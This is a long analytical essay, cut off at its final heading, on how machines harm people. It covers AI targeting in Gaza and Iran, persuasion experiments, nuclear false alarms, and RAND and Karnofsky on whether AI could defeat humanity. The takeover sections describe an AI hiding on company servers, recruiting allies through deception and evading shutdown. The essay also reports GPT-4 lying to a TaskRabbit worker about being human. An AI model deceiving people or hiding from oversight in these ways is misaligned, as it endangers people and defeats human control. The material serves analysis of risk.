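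Disease also appears to have killed more people than violence in other wars. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that the wars in the Democratic Republic of Congo caused 5.4 million deaths between 1998 and 2007, fewer than a tenth of them violent. Critics argued that it had assumed too low a peacetime death rate and so greatly overestimated deaths from disease. If they are right, the total was smaller and violence caused a larger share of it. Olivier Degomme and Debarati Guha-Sapir estimated that about 300,000 more people died than normal during the Darfur conflict in Sudan between 2003 and 2008. They attributed more than 80% of these deaths to causes other than violence, mainly disease.

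In Somalia, Congo and Darfur, however, fighting did more to cause hunger than hunger did to cause fighting. Soldiers and militias burned crops, stole cattle and drove farmers off their land. The evidence for the commenter's claim that hunger would start the fighting is weaker. Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 studies in 2013 and found that a typical swing towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall raised violence between individuals by about 4% and conflict between groups by about 14%, which is far from a general war for food. Failed harvests are one possible reason, but heat may also make people more aggressive. Other researchers dispute the choice of studies.

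A worldwide failure lasting a year or more has never happened, and it could be more violent than these cases. Governments need fuel, radios and a payment system to keep soldiers and police at work. If they lost those too, many countries might come to resemble Somalia in 1992 more than Cuba in 1993. If 500 million people died and violence caused one death in 20, there would be 25 million killings, about 60 times the world's annual homicides. The commenter would then be right that people would kill each other on a terrible scale, though most of the deaths would have other causes.

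### Machines, people or neither?

The deaths from loss of power in Texas and Spain were harm by withdrawal, but that doesn't tell us who was responsible. In Texas, people chose to cut the power because they feared losing the whole grid, though nobody chose who would freeze. Machines had stopped because of ice, and because other people had failed to protect power plants against the cold after a similar freeze ten years earlier. In Spain, too, it would be strange to say that the machines killed anyone. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that investigators found many interacting causes for the excessive voltage behind the blackout.

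Leningrad was different because the German army cut off the city's food on purpose. Its shells and bombs killed only a small fraction of the civilians who died, but we also hold it responsible for those who starved. If an AI system deliberately shut down the world's power stations to kill people, it would make sense to hold it responsible in the same way, because it would have caused the deaths even though no robot had touched anyone.

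Such a system would need its own electricity supply and a way to stop people from switching the power back on by hand. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations, operated the switches manually and restored power within about six hours. Restoring power would have been much harder if the attack had also destroyed large transformers, which Moersdorf and colleagues say take 12 to 24 months to replace.

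If the system did overcome both obstacles, most deaths would come from cold, thirst, hunger and disease rather than from people killing each other. The commenter was therefore right that stopping machines could do far more harm than robots could do with their own arms and wheels. But stopping machines is a poor example of the claim that the best thing for harming a human is another human.

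## How can machines lead people to harm others?

The 2012 commenter would have had a stronger case with examples of machines that get one person to attack another. A machine could do this by advising somebody who already wants to hurt people, persuading somebody who doesn't, recommending targets to soldiers, or giving false information to people who then act on it. These are all enabled harm, as is steering an explosive drone at a soldier, but they don't require a machine with arms, wheels or propellers. The best experiments have studied advice and persuasion, while most of the known deaths come from attacks on targets that software helped to select.

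### Advice

Attackers have asked chatbots for help. According to police, the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot gave him only information that was already public. If so, a search engine might have helped him just as much. To find out whether a chatbot makes attacks easier, researchers have to compare people who use one with people who don't.

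Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made this comparison in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and gave them tasks modelled on the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for eight weeks, and the assessors did not know which group had produced which results.

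Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI helped. The results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the others. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the much lower actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

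Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They chose the combined analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something with one's hands. Novices may also have been unable to tell when an AI's answer was wrong.

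The trial could overstate the danger because the researchers used models without the safety filters that block dangerous questions, and supplied a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find. It could also understate the danger because participants could work only during the sessions, some hardly used the AI, and the models are now old. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

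Developers have described later models as more helpful. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it applied its safeguards for high biological risk as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that people in a trial wrote much better plans with Claude Opus 4.5 than with earlier models, though the plans still contained errors that would make them fail. Both companies were assessing their own products, and a better written plan does not necessarily make a beginner more skilled in the laboratory.

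### Selecting victims

Armies use software to sort through intelligence and recommend targets, which officers then approve or reject. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham described one such system in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew that about one in ten of the software's identifications was wrong.

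At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an error rate of 10%, 3,700 people would be wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either account. Both could be largely true if the rules required an independent examination and busy officers spent only 20 seconds on it.

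American forces used similar software in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance video and other intelligence. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites newspaper reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan.

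That first day averaged one target every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once and had prepared much of the list before the war, so 86 seconds isn't how long somebody spent judging each target. But they had less time than in earlier wars. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff do much of the work on target lists in minutes instead of hours.

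### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on the first day, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the main targeting database still wrongly listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Builders had walled the school off from the compound by about 2017, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field. An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a separate system.

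Staff then entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. Some officers apparently expected the software to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for risks to civilians, and Zee News reports that nobody from those teams had reviewed the site.

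Nearly all of this comes from one Bloomberg investigation, which drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. The Pentagon has not published its own findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* quotes an official who said in October that the inquiry was continuing, though others said it had been almost complete for months. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. The White House dismissed the UN body that received the report.

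Palantir is right that the original error was human. Armies have made the same kind of mistake without such software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had picked the wrong building and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recalls a deadlier mistake from 1988, when the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

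Fast software can increase the number of such mistakes even if it makes none of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every thousand sites on a target list is a school, a clinic or somebody's home. An army that strikes 1,300 targets would hit about one such site, and an army that strikes 13,000 would hit about 13. The total grows with the number of targets unless officers also check each one more carefully. In Iran, they had less time to do so.

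### How closely people check a recommendation

Experiments outside the military suggest that people check less when a machine seems to be checking for them. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% of responses followed it, even though the other instruments contradicted it and the students knew those instruments were reliable.

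Those students had no training in targeting, and nobody's life depended on what they did. Training may help. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a computer or another person. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, but this tendency was weaker among those who knew the most.

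But training is of limited use to officers who have little time to apply it. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target, and "the consequence is that mistakes will be made". Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, sees the speed as an advantage because it lets leaders make better decisions before the enemy can react. Both could be right about different targets. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, but officers can take another day to check a new photograph of a building.

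Software could also do some of the checking. After the strike on Minab, Palantir added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and Zee News reports that it has already found some. Such a tool might have saved the school, since its markings were visible from space. But it could encourage the habit that contributed to the strike if officers assume the tool will catch whatever they miss.

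### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders. It describes four experiments in which 6,923 people typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the first three, the partner argued for a British policy, and the researchers measured how far the conversation moved the participant's agreement on a 0–100 scale, compared with an ordinary chat about something else.

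The human persuaders were experienced and had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

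| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI models | About 12.9 |

The AI models seem to have outperformed the human debaters mainly by writing more. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was very well, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

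In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected neither effect. The shifts in political opinion had also mostly faded after five to ten months. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

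Giving away 21 pence is very different from hurting somebody. Most people approve of feeding children, the participants had just received the money as a bonus, and nobody would punish them for giving it. A person who attacks a neighbour has to overcome conscience, fear of injury and fear of prison. Collins found that even angry people mostly stop at shouting, and most of the men Straus interviewed in Rwanda had joined the violence after officials or neighbours came to them in person. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that people may be more persuasive with those who already know and trust them.

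A chatbot's influence could lead to violence even if it faded within a month, because an attack takes only minutes. Chatbots could also cause many attacks without affecting the average user, because hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week. If they drove one in a million of 500 million users to a serious attack, there would be 500 attacks. That rate is invented for illustration, but an experiment with a few thousand people could not detect an effect so rare.

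The individual cases we know of involve people who were already ill or planning violence. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot companion that he was an assassin and received an admiring reply, but he had sought jobs that would bring him near the royal family before he began talking to it. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, an American with a history of mental illness, killed his mother and then himself. He had posted conversations in which ChatGPT supported his delusions that she was plotting against him, and her estate has sued OpenAI. The chatbot may have made a real difference in his case, but a court would have to separate its effect from that of his illness.

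### Hiring people

A machine could lead people to harm others without persuading them to be violent, by paying them for errands that looked harmless. The best-known example comes from a safety test that OpenAI reported in 2023. Its GPT-4 model needed to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, so it asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to do it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model did not act entirely on its own, because a researcher carried out its commands on the website.

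In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let an AI model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and could ask Andon Labs' staff to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. The staff knew they were part of an experiment. It involved no harm, and it doesn't show that an AI could organise a crime, which would require many people to do the right things in the right order without discussing them with each other.

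People have tricked each other in this way. In February 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they thought they were playing a prank for a television show. Malaysian prosecutors later dropped the murder charges. If the women were telling the truth, the organisers never had to overcome any reluctance to kill, because the women did not know they were killing anyone.

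### False information and nuclear weapons

Munroe's nuclear scenario depends on the same kind of deception, but the people deceived are trained to launch weapons. The computers could pass them false orders or show them an attack that was not happening. Computers have reported nonexistent nuclear attacks several times, though by accident.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other American command centres displayed data from a training exercise as a real, massive Soviet missile attack. The military put bomber and missile crews on alert and sent up fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected a missile, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false.

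The displays failed again on 3 June 1980. They showed missiles launched from submarines, then none, then more, and they showed different numbers at different command centres. Bomber crews started their engines, but the satellites and radars again showed no attack, and the erratic numbers made officers suspicious. Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip that cost less than a dollar. The system continually sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

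The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss, because this time the satellites themselves were wrong. Their sensors registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames, and the computers reported first one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later admitted he had not been sure. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but missiles fired from America would not have come into their view for several more minutes.

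Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and some specialists doubt that his superiors would have done so on a report of five missiles. But he had only minutes to decide, and relations with America had become even worse three weeks earlier, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

In 1979 and 1980, officers discovered the error by checking instruments that were not affected by it. In Munroe's scenario every computer is compromised, so the satellites, radars and screens would all show the same false attack. Officers would have to rely on judgement alone, as Petrov did, and a well-designed deception would show hundreds of missiles instead of five. The false alarms therefore provide only limited reassurance about a deliberate deception, but they do show that people do not automatically believe a screen, especially when believing it would mean killing millions.

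### The Chinese ship

A false report from an AI system nearly led to a military operation in the spring of 2026, according to the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because the report described its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered details of a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding in the standard format of an intelligence report, so officers who received it had no obvious reason to doubt it. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced the report.

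All the details come from anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China might have responded to a boarding with protests and sanctions, but the error should have been stopped sooner. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that similar errors have appeared elsewhere in American intelligence work, that officials have no single set of rules for using AI, and that analysts feel pressure to produce reports faster.

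### Does the person who acts remain the cause?

David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, gave the usual reply to claims that AI was responsible for Minab. According to NDTV, he said that a human had made the decision and that AI had helped with the targeting. On this view, machines that inform or advise people don't do harm.

Petraeus's description may be accurate, but it doesn't settle what caused the deaths. The Florida jury in the Autopilot case divided responsibility between a distracted driver and a carmaker because the harm would not have happened without both. If Maven had flagged the old intelligence, or if an officer had looked at a recent photograph, the children in Minab would probably have lived. We can hold the officers and their commanders responsible, since software cannot be put on trial, and still ask how many people would have died without it.

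How much the machine contributes to the harm differs between the four routes. A chatbot that helps a would-be bomber gives some skill to a person who already intended to attack, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that in mid-2025 it added little. A false alarm could be responsible for almost all of the harm, because the officers who responded to it might never have wanted a war. Targeting software falls between these. American leaders had decided to attack Iran and would have done so without Maven, but they could hardly have struck as many places as quickly.

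Machines therefore probably contribute to many more deaths by helping people kill than by killing anyone themselves. The strike on Minab alone killed more than three times as many people as the 41 workplace deaths in Layne's study, which covered 26 years. But nobody knows how many deaths the software added to the war's total. People wanted these wars and bought the software to fight them, and no machine set people against each other for its own purposes in any of these attacks.

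Because these machines depend on people to act, people can also stop the harm. Petrov judged the reported attack to be a false alarm, and American officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the system used in Iran, and Google let the contract lapse.

However, refusal works only under certain conditions. The two women at Kuala Lumpur airport, if they were telling the truth, did not know there was anything to refuse. The officers preparing targets in Iran had little time to find out whether there was. The Google employees protected their own consciences but did not stop Maven, because Palantir took over. In 2026 Anthropic also quarrelled with the Pentagon, over the use of its models in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government announced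 a ban on the company's products, but The Decoder reports that the military kept using Claude in Iran while it looked for a replacement.

A refusal is therefore most effective when the person is hard to replace at that moment, as Petrov was. A long chain of analysts, lawyers, commanders and weapons crews has many points where such a refusal is possible. When software takes over part of the chain, fewer people see the target before launch, and fewer are able to refuse.

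## Could machines kill most of humanity without human help?

People can refuse to take part in an attack only if the machines need them. If a future AI needed nobody, there would be no one like Petrov to doubt a missile warning and no boarding party to call back. Several writers have tried to work out whether machines could carry out such an attack without human help.

An AI might need people to carry out an attack, and afterwards to run the power stations and repair the computers it depends on. Killing most of humanity would mean more than four billion deaths, far more than any war or epidemic has caused, but it could still leave billions of people alive. Much of the published argument is about extinction, which is much harder to bring about.

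### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it (Vermeer, 2025, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*).

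They found no way for nuclear weapons to do it. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, which is too few to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI detonated them over the places with the most fuel to burn, Vermeer writes, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. He expects some people would survive and might rebuild the population.

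Vermeer's team found disease harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But his team also thought a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle was that the AI would have to separately reach communities that cut themselves off. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length.

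The last scenario was deliberate global warming. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable, including the regions near the poles where people could survive ordinary warming. RAND calls this "a true extinction threat" that might disprove its hypothesis, though it says AI's role is unclear. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes would be enough. An AI could hardly make that much in secret. In 2018 scientists noticed extra emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, of only about 13,000 tonnes a year, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

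RAND concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to kill everyone, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It would have to adopt extinction as its aim, since none of the three scenarios could happen by accident.
- It would have to control key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles.
- It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
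- It would have to keep working without people, because it would still have to deal with the survivors after society had collapsed.

The last two would be difficult to combine, because an AI that relied on human helpers would lose them as its attack succeeded. RAND gives the example of a pandemic spread by AI-controlled drones. According to its report, once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down.

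### Most people or everybody

Vermeer's team was interested only in the death of the whole human species. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us". An AI that killed 99.99% of humanity, more than eight billion people, would not have met their standard.

The same is true of nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. If that is right, existing weapons could kill most of humanity, but other scientists think less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so the death toll could be much lower. RAND considered three ways AI might set off such a war. A government might give it a part in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make them,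 or it might break into the control systems. The deception, much like Munroe's 2012 scenario, works only if people obey.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, argues that the test was also too demanding because an AI could take control without first killing everyone, as conquerors usually do. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. That was about 0.01% of its population, equivalent to roughly a million people worldwide today. The group argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked. It also objects that a superintelligent AI need not use any of RAND's three methods.

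Rotterdam is weak evidence of what an attacker without soldiers could do. Germany had invaded with a large army, and more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the five days of fighting. The Germans then governed largely through Dutch officials. Civil servants registered the country's Jews, Dutch police helped to round them up, and the Nazis murdered about three-quarters of them. The occupation supports the claim that control makes mass killing much easier, but people established that control and did the killing.

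A reader objected that the critics had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only extinction. He was told that an AI in control could order one part of the population to kill another, as governments have done in past genocides. This is close to the 2012 commenter's view, but it also means that the machines would need human help.

Today's systems seem far from either outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

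### Karnofsky's argument

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that an AI would not need a body to defeat humanity. He defines defeat as being able to kill, enslave or confine everyone. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems would coordinate an attack, and asks whether they would win.

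Other writers had imagined a single AI far cleverer than any person. Karnofsky assumes only that an AI could do whatever a person can do at a computer, and relies on numbers instead. Developers need far more computing power to train an AI than to run it, so whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run a great many copies. He assumes 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ a second for each copy:

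10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computers could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 6% of the world's working-age population. These numbers are rough. If each copy took ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects fewer but faster copies, with millions working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much mental work as 100 million at normal speed, so the two estimates are fairly close.

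These copies would have no bodies, but Karnofsky argues that they could earn money online, recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. The allies could rent buildings and servers, which would officially belong to people, so the authorities might not notice them. The AI systems could also hide on a company's own servers while appearing to work for it. From such a base, they could make more copies, design weapons and build factories until they were strong enough to attack.

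Amodei adds that AI could take over driverless cars and other existing robots, and that it might not need a physical presence at all, because people already do a great deal for others they have never met. This is true in any large company, but it explains how an AI could get human labour, not how it could manage without it.

The table separates the parts of the plan that software could carry out from those that would require people or new robots.

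| Step | What software could do | Work people do today | What would have to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | Copy itself to other computers | Build, power and repair data centres | Robots that build and repair |
| Earn money | Trade, write programs, do remote jobs | Make and deliver what the money buys | Automated farms, mines and factories |
| Find a base safe from shutdown | Hide its activity on a company's servers | Rent property, sign contracts, maintain the site | Robots that guard and maintain the site |
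| Use existing drones and vehicles | Steer them | Charge, load and repair them | Robotic ground crews |
| Build an army | Design weapons, order parts | Mine, manufacture, transport and assemble | A supply chain without workers |
| Continue after most people have died | Run on whatever still works | Keep the power and computers going | Self-sufficient AI |

Software could begin every step, but it could not keep any of them going for long without people or much better robots. Karnofsky's essay therefore explains well how machines could organise people against other people, but gives much less detail on how machines could win by themselves.

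### Could an AI build an army unnoticed?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, replied to Karnofsky in a discussion with his readers. He asked what an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million office workers would do next. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The workers would probably realise they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would have to build a port and an airport before the factory, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make rifles, but Lee doubted that they could equip an army for a world war.

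Lee's readers suggested other routes. One imagined a hostile AI in an Amazon warehouse, where staff already pack whatever the computer tells them to. Another imagined one in the system that gives drivers directions. Lee thought these were good examples, but he could not see how an AI would get from traffic jams and toy drones to ruling the world.

Lee's objection is strong against an AI that builds its own army in peacetime. It is weaker if governments build the army for their own reasons and the AI takes control of it later, a possibility Karnofsky also considered. A drone factory in Ukraine, for example, is not reported as suspicious. Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned on them, so he would keep it away from weapons and other key infrastructure. He and Karnofsky disagree mainly about how much control people will hand over. Even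 if an AI took control of the drones, they would still need soldiers to charge and load them.

An AI might hire those people. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, can hire people for physical jobs. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that almost 600,000 people had registered. But Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reports that when the site claimed more than 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job collecting a parcel attracted 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

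The company's own description, published by its investor Y Combinator, mentions newer projects such as a laundromat managed by AI. Even if the site succeeds, collecting parcels and washing clothes are very different from fighting a war. But the registrations suggest that many people don't mind working for software, and people who don't know a job's purpose have no reason to refuse it.

### Self-sufficient AI

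In her post *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) asks when machines could manage without people. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She counts AI as self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She lists some of the work this would involve. Robots would have to maintain the power stations and the buildings that house the computers. To expand, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips and build new data centres. Eventually they would need to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out.

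RAND's fourth capability is less demanding, because an AI whose only goal was to hunt down the survivors would not have to last for centuries. With a large stock of spare parts, it might need no new chips for years, but it would still need power and repairs every day.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. In her post, she thinks it possible within five. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are informed guesses made without a formal model.

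### Hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is software, as she thinks it was for driverless cars. If so, better software could make existing robots much more useful very quickly. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements, whereas a robot can easily crush what it picks up. He compares this with flight, where aeroplanes do some things much better than birds, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

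Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised Rodney Brooks's argument that today's sensors cannot record the touch signals a robot would need to learn from. She also mentioned the reply that driverless cars have cameras worse than human eyes but make up for this with radar and lasers, and that a robot hand might likewise combine several kinds of sensor.

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the company Physical Intelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that its robots could fold laundry and try to clean up a kitchen in a home they had never seen, but he called this the "very, very early beginning". Levine has an incentive to promote his robots, so his caution supports Lee's view. But his examples also suggest that better software can do a lot with simple grippers, as Cotra expects.

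Repair may be the greater difficulty. Lee says a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break down after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Even simple robots can spread slowly. About six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where box-shaped robots from the company Starship delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still have none of its robots. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects low profits and the cost of maintenance. An AI that wanted robots for its own survival would care less about profits, but it would still have to maintain the robots.

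### Reaching a hundred million robots

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid as capable as a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. When Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate once such robots existed and production was doubling every year, he agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it has started.

If humanoid production starts at Bank of America's estimate of 90,000 in 2026 and doubles every year, the total passes 100 million in early 2036 and a billion in 2039. That is very close to Cotra's ten years. It is also within Lee's 10 to 20, but Lee would not start counting yet, because he thinks today's humanoids are not good enough. Much of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from whether today's humanoids count.

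The calculation assumes that the robots never wear out. By 2036 factories would be making about 92 million robots a year, but if each robot lasted only a week, fewer than two million would be working at any time. This is why Lee cares as much about repairs as about production.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, expects much faster growth. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he suggested that superintelligent AI could convert car factories to make robots and create a robot economy within months, much as governments converted industry in wartime. The wartime record suggests a slower pace. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in spring 1941 and took about three years to reach one aircraft an hour, despite having tens of thousands of workers and the urgency of war. A superintelligent planner might avoid many of Ford's mistakes, but it too would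 have to make new machine tools, and it would start with very few robots to install them.

Cotra also considers a path without humanoids, in which a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves from common elements. She doesn't think anyone can safely assume this is very unlikely. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. No such machine exists, so there is little evidence for either view.

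### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

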